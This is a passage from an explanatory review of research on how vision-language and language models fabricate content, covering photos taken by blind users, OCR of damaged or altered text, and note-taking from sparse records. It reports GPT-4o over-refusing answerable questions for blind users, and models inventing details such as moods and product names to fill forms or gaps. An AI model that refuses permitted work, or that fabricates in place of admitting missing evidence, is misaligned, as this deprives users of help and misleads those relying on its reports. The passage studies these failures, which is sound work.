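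Both *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) and Ahmed and colleagues extend the term "mirage" to blank and unrelated pictures, where the model does receive an image. *Detect Before You Leap* also calculates its mirage rate over all inputs, including valid ones, so a system that answers everything has a rate of 75% on its test set. Its figures are therefore not comparable with those from Phantom-0. Ahmed and colleagues say their argument about gaps in the training data covers both mechanisms in *Mirage Probes*.

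Software can prevent some of these errors more easily than others. An app can check whether a message contains an image before passing the question to the model, and a simple test can catch a completely black image. Neither check would catch another patient's chest X-ray, because it is a valid image of the expected kind.

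## Photographs taken by blind people

A blind person who asks an app what is in a tin usually supplies a photograph, but it may be blurred, sideways or missing half the label. Blur weakens the evidence, while bad framing cuts off part of the label, so the picture contains no information about the missing words. A sideways photograph keeps all the information but is probably atypical input.

### Why the pictures have these flaws

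In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly use AI to describe images. Two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part. Most needed two or three attempts.

Someone who cannot see the screen cannot check whether a product is in focus or inside the frame, and may not know which side of a can shows the name or which way up the text is. Some respondents also had other disabilities that made it hard to hold the camera steady. The apps help only partly. Microsoft's Seeing AI beeps to guide the camera, but 27 of the 41 people who commented on this had mixed or bad experiences with it. Be My AI can report that a picture is unclear, but only after the user has taken it, and often without explaining how to fix it. One respondent pointed out that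 many users have been blind since birth, and "how to deal with photos completely escapes us".

The team took its test photographs from VizWiz, a collection that grew out of an app that blind people used to send a picture and a question to sighted helpers. It started with 14,398 photographs that contained text and most crowdworkers could describe. At least four out of five crowdworkers had noted the same kind of flaw in 5,432 of them. Only 2,599 were clearly free of flaws.

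### Accuracy on 1,859 products

Garg and colleagues kept photographs from these two groups that showed a single packaged product, such as food, medicine or detergent. Four researchers recorded the product, brand and variety in each one, searching online when they were unsure, and a second researcher checked every entry. They dropped any photograph whose product they could not identify confidently, which left 729 clean photographs and 1,130 flawed ones.

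Four models then described every photograph, and the researchers judged all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model wrote each one. They counted a caption as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, but allowed small spelling mistakes. The table shows the percentage of correct captions.

| Model | Clean | All flawed | One flaw | Several flaws | Blurred, badly framed and rotated |
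|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5 | 74.9 | 82.8 | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 66.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1 | 44.1 | 55.7 | 36.1 | 27.3 |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8 | 36.1 | 48.3 | 27.8 | 15.9 |

The high scores on clean photographs suggest that the two commercial models know these kinds of products well, so most of their errors on the flawed photographs probably come from the flaws. The comparison is inexact because the two sets of photographs show different products. The percentages are also out of date, since newer models have superseded all four. The team ran Llama and Molmo in a compressed form, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat.

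A regression on all the captions estimates the effect of each flaw. For GPT-4.1 and an ordinary flat label, blur cuts the odds of a correct caption by 88%, bad framing by 84% and rotation by 79%. A change in odds looks larger than the change in accuracy. For blur, predicted accuracy falls from 97% to

1 / (1 + exp(−(3.64 − 2.14))) ≈ 82%

The regression, which also estimates how flaws interact, predicts 70% accuracy for a photograph that is both blurred and badly framed. If the effects of the two flaws added up on this scale, the predicted accuracy would be 41%. A second flaw therefore lowers accuracy less than the first, perhaps because both flaws tend to remove the same fine print.

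Rotation provides the clearest evidence about atypical input because it removes nothing from the label. On the 55 photographs whose only flaw was rotation, GPT-4.1 was correct on 89.1% and Molmo on only 34.5%. Molmo evidently failed to use information that was in the picture.

### When the model fills in the label

Expectations about products often help models read labels that are partly cut off. One photograph cut off part of the name on a bag of Tide Pods, a laundry detergent. GPT-4.1 and Gemini supplied the missing letters, "Tid" and "DS". Llama named Tide but not Pods, and Molmo mentioned only a letter "e". On a box of Mucinex, a medicine for chest congestion, the edge of the photograph cut the M in half. GPT-4.1 and Gemini wrote the correct name, while Llama and Molmo wrote "Aucinex", which may be closer to the visible shapes.

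The same habit produces errors when the most likely product is not the one in the picture. Another photograph showed a blue twelve-pack of Sprite Zero, with the word "zero" visible but the brand name out of frame. GPT-4.1 wrote Dr Pepper, while Gemini, Llama and Molmo all wrote Pepsi, presumably because they had learned similar expectations. Such shared guesses limit what users can learn from comparing several descriptions, an approach that Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested with blind users in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*.

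Molmo also described a carton of O Organics almond milk as "possibly by Horizon Organic", a different brand. Garg and colleagues think it relied on the word "organics" and ignored the carton's design, which looks nothing like Horizon's. This error is closer to rewriting than to pure invention, because part of the real name was legible. The photograph showed enough for GPT-4.1 to name the brand correctly.

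### What the accuracy scores mix together

Garg and colleagues did not count invented details separately. A caption counts as incorrect whether it leaves out the brand or makes one up, and a caption marked correct can still contain false details. Their paper includes examples of all three.

| Photograph | Caption | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred lid of a Yoplait yogurt | GPT-4.1: a can whose brand is "not identifiable" | Incorrect |
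| The same lid | Gemini: a chocolate with "GODIVA" on the wrapper | Incorrect |
| Mucinex box with half the M missing | GPT-4.1: right product and brand, but no mention of "maximum strength" | Incorrect |
| Second photograph of a Mucinex box | GPT-4.1: 14 tablets | Correct |
| The same photograph | Gemini: 10 tablets | Correct |
| Honey Nut Cheerios, made by General Mills | Molmo: brand is Kellogg's | Correct |

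At least one of the tablet counts must be wrong, but the team did not check the number of tablets. GPT-4.1's fall from 98.5% to 74.9% therefore does not measure how much more it fabricates, because the fall includes some omissions and misses some fabrications.

The prompt probably encouraged guessing. It asked for the brand and variety but told the models not to mention blur or that a product was only partly visible, so a model that followed it could not explain why it had left something out. Some models did not follow it. When a photograph of a McCormick seasoning packet showed only the first word of "Great Guacamole", Molmo wrote "Great (partially visible)", while GPT-4.1 completed the name as "Great Sample" and Gemini as "Great American Potato". All three captions were counted as incorrect, although only Molmo's indicated that something was missing.

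The researchers dropped the photographs they could not identify. Those photographs offered the least evidence and gave a model the most reason to fall back on its expectations, so accuracy in daily use is probably lower than the study reports. The study also compares clean and flawed pictures taken only by blind people. This comparison measures how much the flaws reduce accuracy, but not how much worse the models serve blind users than sighted ones overall.

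In the survey, respondents rated how often they encountered different caption errors, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Missing information averaged 3.8, extra incorrect details 3.0 and completely made-up captions 2.7. Omissions may be more common, but people can report only the errors they notice, and without sight it is easier to notice that a caption omits a flavour than that it gives a plausible wrong one.

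### Invented details in daily use

A diary study by Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, comes closer to counting fabrications. The researchers gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and tracked each person's use for two weeks in late 2024. The app first described each photograph in one sentence, and users could then ask questions about it.

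About 8% of the first descriptions contained at least one detail that the picture did not support. The researchers called these details hallucinations, but their definition also covers misreadings, such as a wrong seat number on a plane. Each first description was also only one sentence long, which left little room for invention.

The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs, GPT-4o got 22.2% wrong or partly wrong. For questions about text and graphics the figure was 34.6%, and the errors included wrong cooking times and medicine doses. The study did not compare clear photographs with flawed ones, so it does not show how many of these errors came from poor pictures.

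GPT-4o declined to answer 10.8% of the 549 questions, often because it treated text or people as sensitive, regardless of the quality of the evidence. It refused to read names and addresses in some users' letters, but read out another user's salary details in full. When text was unreadable, it gave a confident-sounding answer instead of declining.

### Questions the photograph cannot answer

VizWiz also contains the questions blind people asked about their photographs, and marks which ones can't be answered from the picture. For example, someone might ask for an expiry date when the photograph shows only the front of the packet. Any specific date a model then gives is a fabrication, even if it happens to be right.

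The result depends heavily on how researchers put the question. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) criticizes VizWiz and similar tests for usually asking the model outright to identify unanswerable questions. That measures whether a model can judge a picture when prompted, but a person using an app needs it to flag an unanswerable question without being asked.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, tested both situations on 512 VizWiz questions, 166 of which were unanswerable. With a prompt that did not mention declining, five small open models declined only 11 to 25% of the unanswerable questions and answered the rest. At most about one in seven of their refusals was to an answerable question.

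The team then told the models that they could decline, and changed how the models chose each word so that this instruction kept its effect. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the five models. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Unanswerable questions it declined | Answerable questions it declined |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 27 of 166 | 1 of 346 |
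| Instruction and changed decoding | 117 of 166 | 58 of 346 |

Qwen3-VL could evidently recognize many of the photographs that didn't contain an answer, since it declined 90 more of them without any further training. But it also declined about one in six questions that could be answered. That may be acceptable to someone checking a medicine, but it may not be to someone choosing between two tins of soup.

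### Newer models and lost details

The closest evidence for recent commercial models comes from *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), although its pictures were not taken by blind people. *Know When to Zoom* tested seven models on 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large pictures, such as street scenes and satellite images. Online services often shrink a large photograph before the model receives it. For instance, a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels reaches Claude at 2,212 by 1,659, so small print in a sharp photograph can become illegible.

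Each question included the option to answer that the image did not show enough detail to tell. Vohra and Xu looked at the questions a model got wrong when given only the whole photograph but right when it was also given enlarged sections of it. In most of these cases, the whole photograph had probably lost the detail, although a few may be due to chance.

| Model | Chose "not enough detail" | Confident wrong answer |
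|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 43% |

The Claude models were wrong about as often in the remaining cases, but usually stated low confidence, a warning that an app could pass on to the user. The Gemini models stated high confidence in all their wrong answers. All of these models were better at declining to answer than the small models on VizWiz with a plain prompt, but the two tests are not comparable, because here "not enough detail" was one of the listed options.

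In a separate test, Vohra and Xu showed the models random five-character codes printed too small to read, and the models rarely claimed to have read them. Vohra and Xu think the difference is mainly due to the format, since a multiple-choice question always includes a plausible guess. The result also fits the account of priors. All random codes are equally likely, so a model that cannot read one has no likely answer to guess. It can make a likelier guess at the name on a soup tin, because a few brands are far more common than the rest.

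## Transcribing damaged pages and unusual spelling

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of a page into text. When a model can't read a word, it can often make a reasonable guess from the words around it. This helps when the guess is right, but it can also lead the model to fabricate text where nothing is readable and to change text that is clear but unlikely.

### How older OCR differs from a VLM

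In older OCR programs, one part finds the lines of text on the page, then another moves along each line and matches the shapes to characters. Like the CTC speech recognizers, these programs do not predict the next character from the text they have already written. The length of the line limits how much they can write, and they can only output characters from a fixed alphabet.

A VLM uses the text so far, and nothing in its design stops it from writing more than the page contains or something else entirely.

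Karamolegkou and colleagues compared five open VLMs with two older programs, Kraken and Tesseract, on 90 pages of Ancient Greek and 140 pages of Arabic from printed books. Only the VLMs repeated text endlessly, inserted stray formatting code, or put Latin letters in the middle of Arabic lines. These errors were rare. For example, no VLM repeated text endlessly on more than 1.5% of the Arabic lines.

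The older design did not guarantee accuracy. On Arabic, Kraken had the lowest median character error rate (CER), 3.1%, and Tesseract had the highest, 24.6%, with all five VLMs in between. The versions of Kraken in this test were trained on similar books, while Tesseract was trained mainly on modern or computer-generated print. On Greek, Kraken tied with LightOnOCR-1B, a small VLM built for OCR, at 4.1%. But Kraken transcribed 53% of the Greek lines perfectly and LightOnOCR only 27%, so someone correcting LightOnOCR's transcript would have to fix many more lines.

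### Records of the Uruguayan dictatorship

The Berrutti Archive holds more than three million pages of microfilm, most of them typewritten reports from government agencies under Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Gardella and colleagues tested 17 open OCR systems on 175 pages that the country's human rights institution had cleared for release. The scans have no greys, only black and white, so scratches and specks on the film look much like ink. Because the archive is sensitive, the team ran every model on its own computers, which ruled out commercial services such as Gemini.

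| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Qwen 3.6, standard mode | General VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% |
| Surya | VLM for OCR | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Older OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Older OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the best median CER, but its mean was worse than DocTR's. Its mean was so far above its median because it transcribed most pages very well and a few very badly. For example, if one page in ten had a CER of 100% and the rest were at the median, the mean would be about 11.5%.

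Most of the worst failures probably did not involve invented content. Some models skipped large parts of a page, and others got stuck repeating a fragment, often after a long row of dots. Failures like these sharply raise the character error rate (CER), and they are easy to see when the transcript is compared with the page.

Most of the VLMs invented words for an unreadable patch of film, and such inventions are harder to find. Only models that accept free-form prompts were instructed to mark unreadable text as illegible and told "Do not invent missing text". Several of the VLMs built for OCR have a fixed prompt, so some of the invented words may come from models that never received the instruction.

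Models also fabricated text when the page was legible. Some added people to clearly typed lists, possibly because a list makes another entry likely. Others replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, again mostly in legible text. A model can predict from context that a name comes next, but rarely which name, so its prior doesn't favor the right one.

Surya's prior seems to come largely from English. When a word was hard to read, it often produced an English word, although the documents are in Spanish. It also corrected fewer Spanish misspellings than the other VLMs did, which would follow if it had learned less Spanish.

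These errors matter more in this archive than in most others because researchers and human rights investigators use such records to reconstruct what the state did and identify its victims. An invented name in a police list could connect someone to events they had no part in, and a swapped name could hide a real victim from a relative searching the archive. If a model invented one name per thousand pages, the full archive would contain about 3,000 invented names, all in fluent Spanish text that gives readers no reason to check the film.

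The examples do not provide such a rate, though, because Gardella and colleagues picked them to illustrate kinds of failure and did not count how often each occurred. The study therefore shows that VLMs fabricate on unreadable patches, but not how much more often they do so there than on clear text.

### Documents with some characters hidden

A benchmark called KIE-HVQA comes closer to measuring what models do with gaps. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, took images of receipts, identity cards and other documents, then blurred or covered parts of the answers to 400 questions. They put each character of the answer into one of three classes:

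- legible characters, which the model should copy
- partly hidden characters that a person could still recognize, which the model should report as unclear but include in its answer
- unrecognizable characters, which the model should replace with a space

Suppose the word is "Beautiful", with the "e" partly covered and the "t" and "i" completely covered. The right answer is "Beau  ful". A model that writes "Beautiful" guesses the word correctly but still fails the test, because guessing covered characters in the same way would produce a false digit in an identity number.

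The table gives the average scores of three commercial models that had no special training for the task. A score of 100% means a perfect match. Newer models have since replaced all three.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 34.6% | 33.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 22.8% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 33.7% | 26.2% | 26.6% |

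GPT-4o and Claude probably lost many points because of the unfamiliar answer format, which requires a model to report clear and unclear characters separately. Both scored worse on the clear characters than on the unclear ones, which makes no sense if the scores reflect how well they read. Their low scores therefore don't measure fabrication. A small model that the team trained on the task, partly with reinforcement learning, averaged about 58%.

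The scoring also penalizes guesses only lightly. Like CER, it counts the single-character changes that turn one text into the other (the edit distance):

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

"Beautiful" differs from "Beau  ful" in two of nine characters, so the forbidden guess still scores 1 − 2/9, or 78%. Labelling each character's legibility is a good idea, but a clearer measure would be how often a model writes anything where a character is unrecognizable, which the team does not report.

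The labels are also uncertain. The team had several models, including GPT and Qwen models, look at each damaged character in isolation and judge whether it was visible, so models from the same families as some of those tested helped decide the right answers.

### Clear print with altered words

Lee and colleagues' test set, FaithC4, contains altered characters that are printed clearly, whereas KIE-HVQA hides characters. FaithC4 consists of 1,455 single pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean. The team altered about 5% of the characters on each page, in up to three separate versions. The scrambled version reorders the letters of a word, so "standard" might become "sdanartd". The random version changes every letter of a chosen word, as in "xkpmewqi". The lookalike version replaces letters with similar shapes, as in "stsndord".

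A correct transcript reproduces what the page shows, including misspellings. A careful reader could usually produce one, though some lookalikes, such as "rn" and "m", are nearly indistinguishable in small type.

Lee and colleagues ran 15 systems on these pages and classified the systems' errors on altered words. In the scrambled English version, olmOCR-2-7B restored the original word in 58.63% of these errors, compared with 27.35% for the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00% for Gemini 3 Flash, Tesseract and DocTR.

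These percentages must be shares of the errors, not of the altered words as Lee and colleagues describe them. The categories add up to 100%, which leaves no room for words that a model transcribed correctly. Also, scrambled words made up 7.3% of each page on average, so restoring 58.63% of them would alone have raised olmOCR's word error rate by 4.3 percentage points, but the rate rose by only 3.4. A better estimate of how often each system restored scrambled words is its error rate on those words multiplied by the share of errors that were restorations.

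| System | Error rate on scrambled words | Errors that restored the original | Scrambled words restored (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.49% | 1.65% | 0.06% |
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0.00% | 0% |
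| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0.00% | 0% |

Rewriting is therefore much rarer than in the headline figures. olmOCR restored about 3% of the scrambled words, not 59%, while the older OCR systems Tesseract and DocTR never restored any. Even a 1% rate matters to someone who needs an exact copy, such as an editor of historical letters, because a restored word looks like a correct one.

### Whether strong expectations must cause rewriting

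Lee and colleagues argue that systems with stronger language priors rewrite more. They did not measure those priors, and several of their results fit the argument poorly.

Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest counterexample. As a large general-purpose model, it has presumably learned English spelling at least as well as olmOCR, yet none of its errors restored the original word, even though its error rate implies roughly 120 errors on some 20,000 scrambled words. Gemini 2.5 Flash made many more errors but hardly ever restored a word either, which suggests that accurate vision is not the whole explanation. Google may have trained these models to copy text literally, but it has not said so in connection with these results.

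Results across model sizes support the same conclusion. Larger language models generally predict text better, but the larger Qwen3.5 models were not consistently worse at copying scrambled words. Scrambling raised the word error rate by 1.8 percentage points for the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters), 1.0 for the 2-billion model and 1.4 for the largest (27 billion).

All this agrees with Bayes' rule, since even a model with a strong prior for standard spelling will copy "sdanartd" if it reads the letters precisely enough. The prior also depends on the task. A model that has learned that transcripts should preserve typos will assign typos a higher probability there, even if it would never produce one in its own writing.

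An experiment with prompts supports this second point. The team warned Qwen3-VL-4B that the page might contain typos and scrambled words and told it not to correct them. Scrambling then raised its word error rate by 1.07 percentage points instead of 2.04. But on unaltered pages, the warning increased the word error rate from 0.29% to 0.66%. The model may have treated correct words as possible typos, and correct words far outnumber typos on most pages.

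### Short words and neighbouring words

To see which words a model rewrites, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read only that word. It restored the normal spelling of 20 of 409 scrambled words (4.9%), about four times its rate when reading whole pages.

| Length of word | Number of words | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4 letters | 66 | 7.6% |
| 5 letters | 72 | 8.3% |
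| 6 letters | 70 | 10.0% |
| 7 letters | 63 | 3.2% |
| 8 or more letters | 138 | 0% |

Scrambling a long word usually moves more letters, and each misplaced letter is further evidence against the original spelling. Lee and colleagues see a sharp cutoff between seven and eight letters, but 20 restored words are too few to tell a cutoff from a steep decline. They tested the effect of length on only this one model.

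In several layers, the model attended more to a scrambled word than to the same word spelled correctly, up to 2.1 times as much, so it was not ignoring the altered words. Of the 20 times it restored the correct spelling, 19 came from the quarter of cases in which its final-layer activations were closest to those for the correct spelling. The team concludes that this similarity determines whether the model rewrites the word. But the similarity could equally be a consequence of the rewriting, because a model about to write the correct spelling should have much the same final-layer activations whichever spelling is on the page.

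Sometimes the model named a different word from elsewhere on the page. When the highlighted word was an altered form of "health", it answered "keto", a prominent word in that document. Unrelated answers made up about 4% of responses when the word was altered and 2.8% when it was intact. Lee and colleagues think the alteration caused such answers, but in most of these cases the model had probably failed to find the highlight.

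Altered words also led to errors in the rest of the page. Scrambling some words raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words from 0.40% to 2.93%. The rate rose from 0.42% to 3.76% for olmOCR, but only from 0.35% to 0.41% for Gemini 3 Flash. On an average English page of 599 words, Qwen3-VL would make about 16 errors on the unaltered words and fewer than two on the scrambled ones, because there are far more unaltered words.

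This result means that when a document is badly spelled, its correctly spelled words are at risk of being mistranscribed too. It is less clear what kind of errors these were, because the count includes missing words, and one skipped line would add a dozen or so errors at once. A decoder that uses its own earlier output could plausibly lose its place after an unusual word and omit text rather than invent it.

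### Less visual detail, more guessing

If the account of priors is right, unlikely text should cause more errors when a model has less visual information. DeepSeek-OCR, an open vision-language model, allows a direct test because it can compress a page to different degrees. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran it in three modes on the text of 112 English pages. The Tiny mode gives the decoder the least visual information and Base the most. The table shows precision, roughly the share of the transcript that matches the page.

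| Mode | Ordinary text | Some words replaced with absurd ones | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 88.0% | 76.8% | 19.8% |
| Small | 95.2% | 91.6% | 42.1% |
| Base | 97.9% | 97.3% | 61.7% |

Absurd words lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in the Tiny mode and by less than one in the Base mode. The text was the same in both modes, so the difference must come from the amount of visual information the decoder received. This is some of the best evidence that a model relies more on which words are likely as its input weakens.

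The errors often read naturally. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "the Squeaker" as "Square". It restored "ayreadl" to "already", but it changed "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", to "expected". A reader wouldn't notice either of the last two changes, and the second alters the meaning of the sentence.

Random letters are a harsher test, and the results are less clear. Liang and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination". On ordinary pages, context helps the model read the text correctly, just as it helps people read bad handwriting. The random text also mixed capitals and small letters, which are hard to tell apart in pairs such as "o" and "O" without a familiar word around them. The output on random text was mostly gibberish, such as "E'vuol" for "EYuoV", which no reader would mistake for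 a good transcript.

PaddleOCR-v5, an older type of system that works in separate stages, read the same random letters with 89.5% precision, only 4.9 points lower than on ordinary text. The letters were therefore legible to a program that did not need them to form words. But MinerU, which also works in stages, scored below 10% because it treated the whole page as a single block of text.

### Ancient Greek and Arabic

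Karamolegkou and colleagues ran a similar test in Greek and Arabic, two scripts that are less common in training data. Shuffling the order of words hardly changed the VLMs' error rates, but shuffling letters raised their median CER by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic. The increase for Kraken and Tesseract was between 2.5 and 6 points. Expectations about spelling therefore seem to matter much more to OCR than expectations about grammar.

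As the team acknowledges, the VLMs may have had trouble with unfamiliar letter sequences, so these increases do not show that the models were restoring words. In the most extreme version, the team mixed letters across word boundaries, which left no original words to restore. Kraken and Tesseract also did somewhat worse on the shuffled text, so even older programs seem to learn which letters tend to go together.

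The errors on the real book pages are more informative about rewriting. When VLMs misread the letters of an Arabic word, they produced a real word 44.5% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract. Such errors are harder for a proofreader to spot. The differences were smaller in Greek, where the shares were 27.2%, 17.1% and 21.2%. One of the five VLMs was no more likely than Kraken to produce a real word.

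A wrong real word could be a guess from context or a misreading of the letters. To distinguish them, the team calculated how much the image contributed to each token t that a model wrote:

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

Both probabilities also depend on the transcript up to that point. A gain near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write the token without seeing the page.

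For olmOCR, the median gain for wrong whole words in Greek was 0.17, so the image made them only about 1.2 times as likely. For Qwen3-VL-8B it was 1.97, so the image made them about seven times as likely. Both models replaced Greek words with other Greek words, but olmOCR's errors came mostly from context, while Qwen3-VL's came from misreading something on the page. In Arabic, the image contributed substantially to such errors in all three models that the team could analyse.

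Making a model rely more on the image might therefore reduce olmOCR's errors but not Qwen3-VL's. The team tried several decoding changes of this kind, and some that improved results in one script worsened them in the other.

### Writing by children, people with dyslexia and second-language writers

People with dyslexia, young children and people writing in a second language often produce text that a VLM might rewrite. There is very little direct evidence about how VLMs transcribe their writing.

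*From Scribbles to Text* (Rangasrinivasan, Sumi and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models "often autocorrect or misinterpret" the spelling mistakes and mirrored letters in children's handwriting. Specialists use these features to identify dyslexia and dysgraphia (difficulty with handwriting), so a corrected transcript removes the signs they are looking for. To discourage correction, the team built a recognizer that outputs one character at a time, and they gave it 220 symbols so that it could record a reversed letter as reversed.

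Programs that recognize one character at a time fail differently. In *Towards Accessible Learning* (2024), one such program read handwriting with signs of dysgraphia. It transcribed the Malay sentence "baju itu baru dibeli oleh emak" as "eejo ido baro dibeli oleb bmgk". The transcript is poor, but no reader would mistake it for what the child meant to write.

In *Evaluation of Optical Character Recognition Accuracy of Claude Opus 4*, Yeşilyurt (2025) photographed 30 essays that university students in Türkiye had handwritten in English as a second language, and told Claude Opus 4 to transcribe them without corrections. The model, which newer Claude models have since replaced, got 96.5% of the words right on average, but its errors distorted more than a fifth of the sentences in the average essay. The study found 11 passages in the transcripts with no traceable source in the handwriting, and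 18 errors that changed the meaning of a grammatical sentence.

These counts can't show whether second-language writing makes fabrication more likely, because the study had no essays by native speakers for comparison. It also did not count corrected spellings separately. The students typed the reference transcripts themselves and may have fixed some of their own mistakes as they typed. If so, a correction by Claude would have counted as accurate.

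No study appears to have measured how often VLMs correct the spelling of people with dyslexia, or compared the rate with other writers'. The results from FaithC4 give some reason to expect a problem. Many real misspellings change only a letter or two, which leaves the word close to its usual form, and Qwen3-VL restored words most often when its activations stayed close to those for the usual spelling. Handwriting also gives a model weaker evidence than clean type. But scrambled print is only a rough substitute for a child's spelling, because misspellings such as "sed" for "said" don't rearrange letters.

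A person with dyslexia who photographs a shopping list may want the model to silently correct the spelling, but a teacher marking a spelling test needs to see the mistakes. Even for the shopping list, the corrections are only useful if they are accurate. Liang and Zhang (2025) tested whether several models, including GPT-4o and Claude, could find and correct real spelling errors in images of English and Chinese text, in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*. The models did considerably worse than people, especially at choosing the right correction.

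## Summaries and notes made from thin records

Many doctors and social workers now record conversations and let software write the notes. The software transcribes the speech, and a language model summarizes the transcript. The speech recognizer can invent words that end up in the note, but the language model can also fabricate content when the transcript is perfect. The risk is easiest to see when the note is expected to cover a topic that the conversation never reached.

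Language models often invent an answer when the source contains none, and having to fill in a rigid form makes some models much more likely to do so. The evidence is weaker for ordinary summaries. Nobody seems to have shortened the same documents step by step and counted the invented details in the summaries at each length.

### A short call and a full form

Doctors often write notes in four parts, known as SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment and plan. Suppose a patient phones about a cough and the doctor recommends rest. Nobody mentions an examination, but the note template has a line for chest findings.

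Suppose also that this line says "chest clear" in 70% of past notes about coughs, reports wheezing in 20%, and says "not examined" in 10%. Doctors sometimes examine people without describing the findings aloud, so the lack of any mention does not settle the matter. Say that it occurs in 5% of consultations with an examination and 90% of those without one. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

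| Entry | Prior | Chance of no mention | If the form allows all three | If it allows only findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest clear | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Wheezing | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Not examined | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.67 | – |

If the transcript doesn't mention a chest exam and the form allows only findings, the most probable entry is "chest clear", although the doctor probably didn't examine the patient. Allowing "not examined" corrects this, but the entry is still a guess about what happened. "Not discussed" would be true whether or not there was an exam, and the model would only have to check the transcript to choose it.

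Some developers already write such options into their prompts. Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, told GPT-5.4 and two other models to write "No information provided" in empty sections and not to add normal examination findings. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) rules out adding routine plan items, such as a referral, that nobody discussed. Faisal did not test the models without these instructions, so the results do not show how much the instructions help.

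Another solution is to ask the doctor. The system in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) compares the draft note with the transcript and asks one question about the most important gap, or none if the draft is adequate. The doctor knows whether an examination took place, but even a perfect summarizer may be unable to tell from the recording.

### Changing only the form

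In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested how much the answer format affects fabrication. Usman gave thirteen models social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked them to describe how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty field, or in a form that required an answer in every field. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

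| Model | Prose | Form with a way to decline | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly, since it almost always admitted in prose that it had no evidence. Its 100% fabrication rate is partly a result of the test's design, because the required fields had no honest answer. A model could avoid fabricating only by breaking the format. Haiku did this every time, which is honest, but software expecting a completed form would treat it as a failure.

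For most of the nine open models, the form made little difference because they already fabricated in prose. They also made little use of the form's "not discussed" option, so including it does not guarantee that a model will use it. Usman writes that all nine ignored the option, but this is too strong for Gemma 4 26B, whose fabrication rate fell from 88% in prose to 60% with the form.

In a second experiment, closer to note-taking, Usman gave the four commercial models customer support tickets stating that nobody had transcribed the call. On the form with required answers, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 cases. For example, it inferred frustration from a high priority and three earlier contacts. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in that field. The three Claude models fabricated nothing. When the tickets included the transcript, all four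 models filled in every field correctly.

GPT-5.5 fabricated only when the transcript was missing and the field did not allow an honest answer. Usman expects the same with medical records but did not test any. The effect may be smaller there because most sections of a SOAP note are free text, so a model can write that something is missing. Newer models have since replaced the commercial models tested.

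*Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation* (2025) offers some support from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. It reports that allowing "null" as a placeholder in a template substantially reduced hallucination in these models.

### Training summaries that add facts

A second pressure to fabricate comes from training examples in which the summary contains information that the source lacks. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez and colleagues, 2020) examined models trained on XSum, a set of 226,711 BBC articles. The summary for each article was the introductory sentence that the journalist had written for it.

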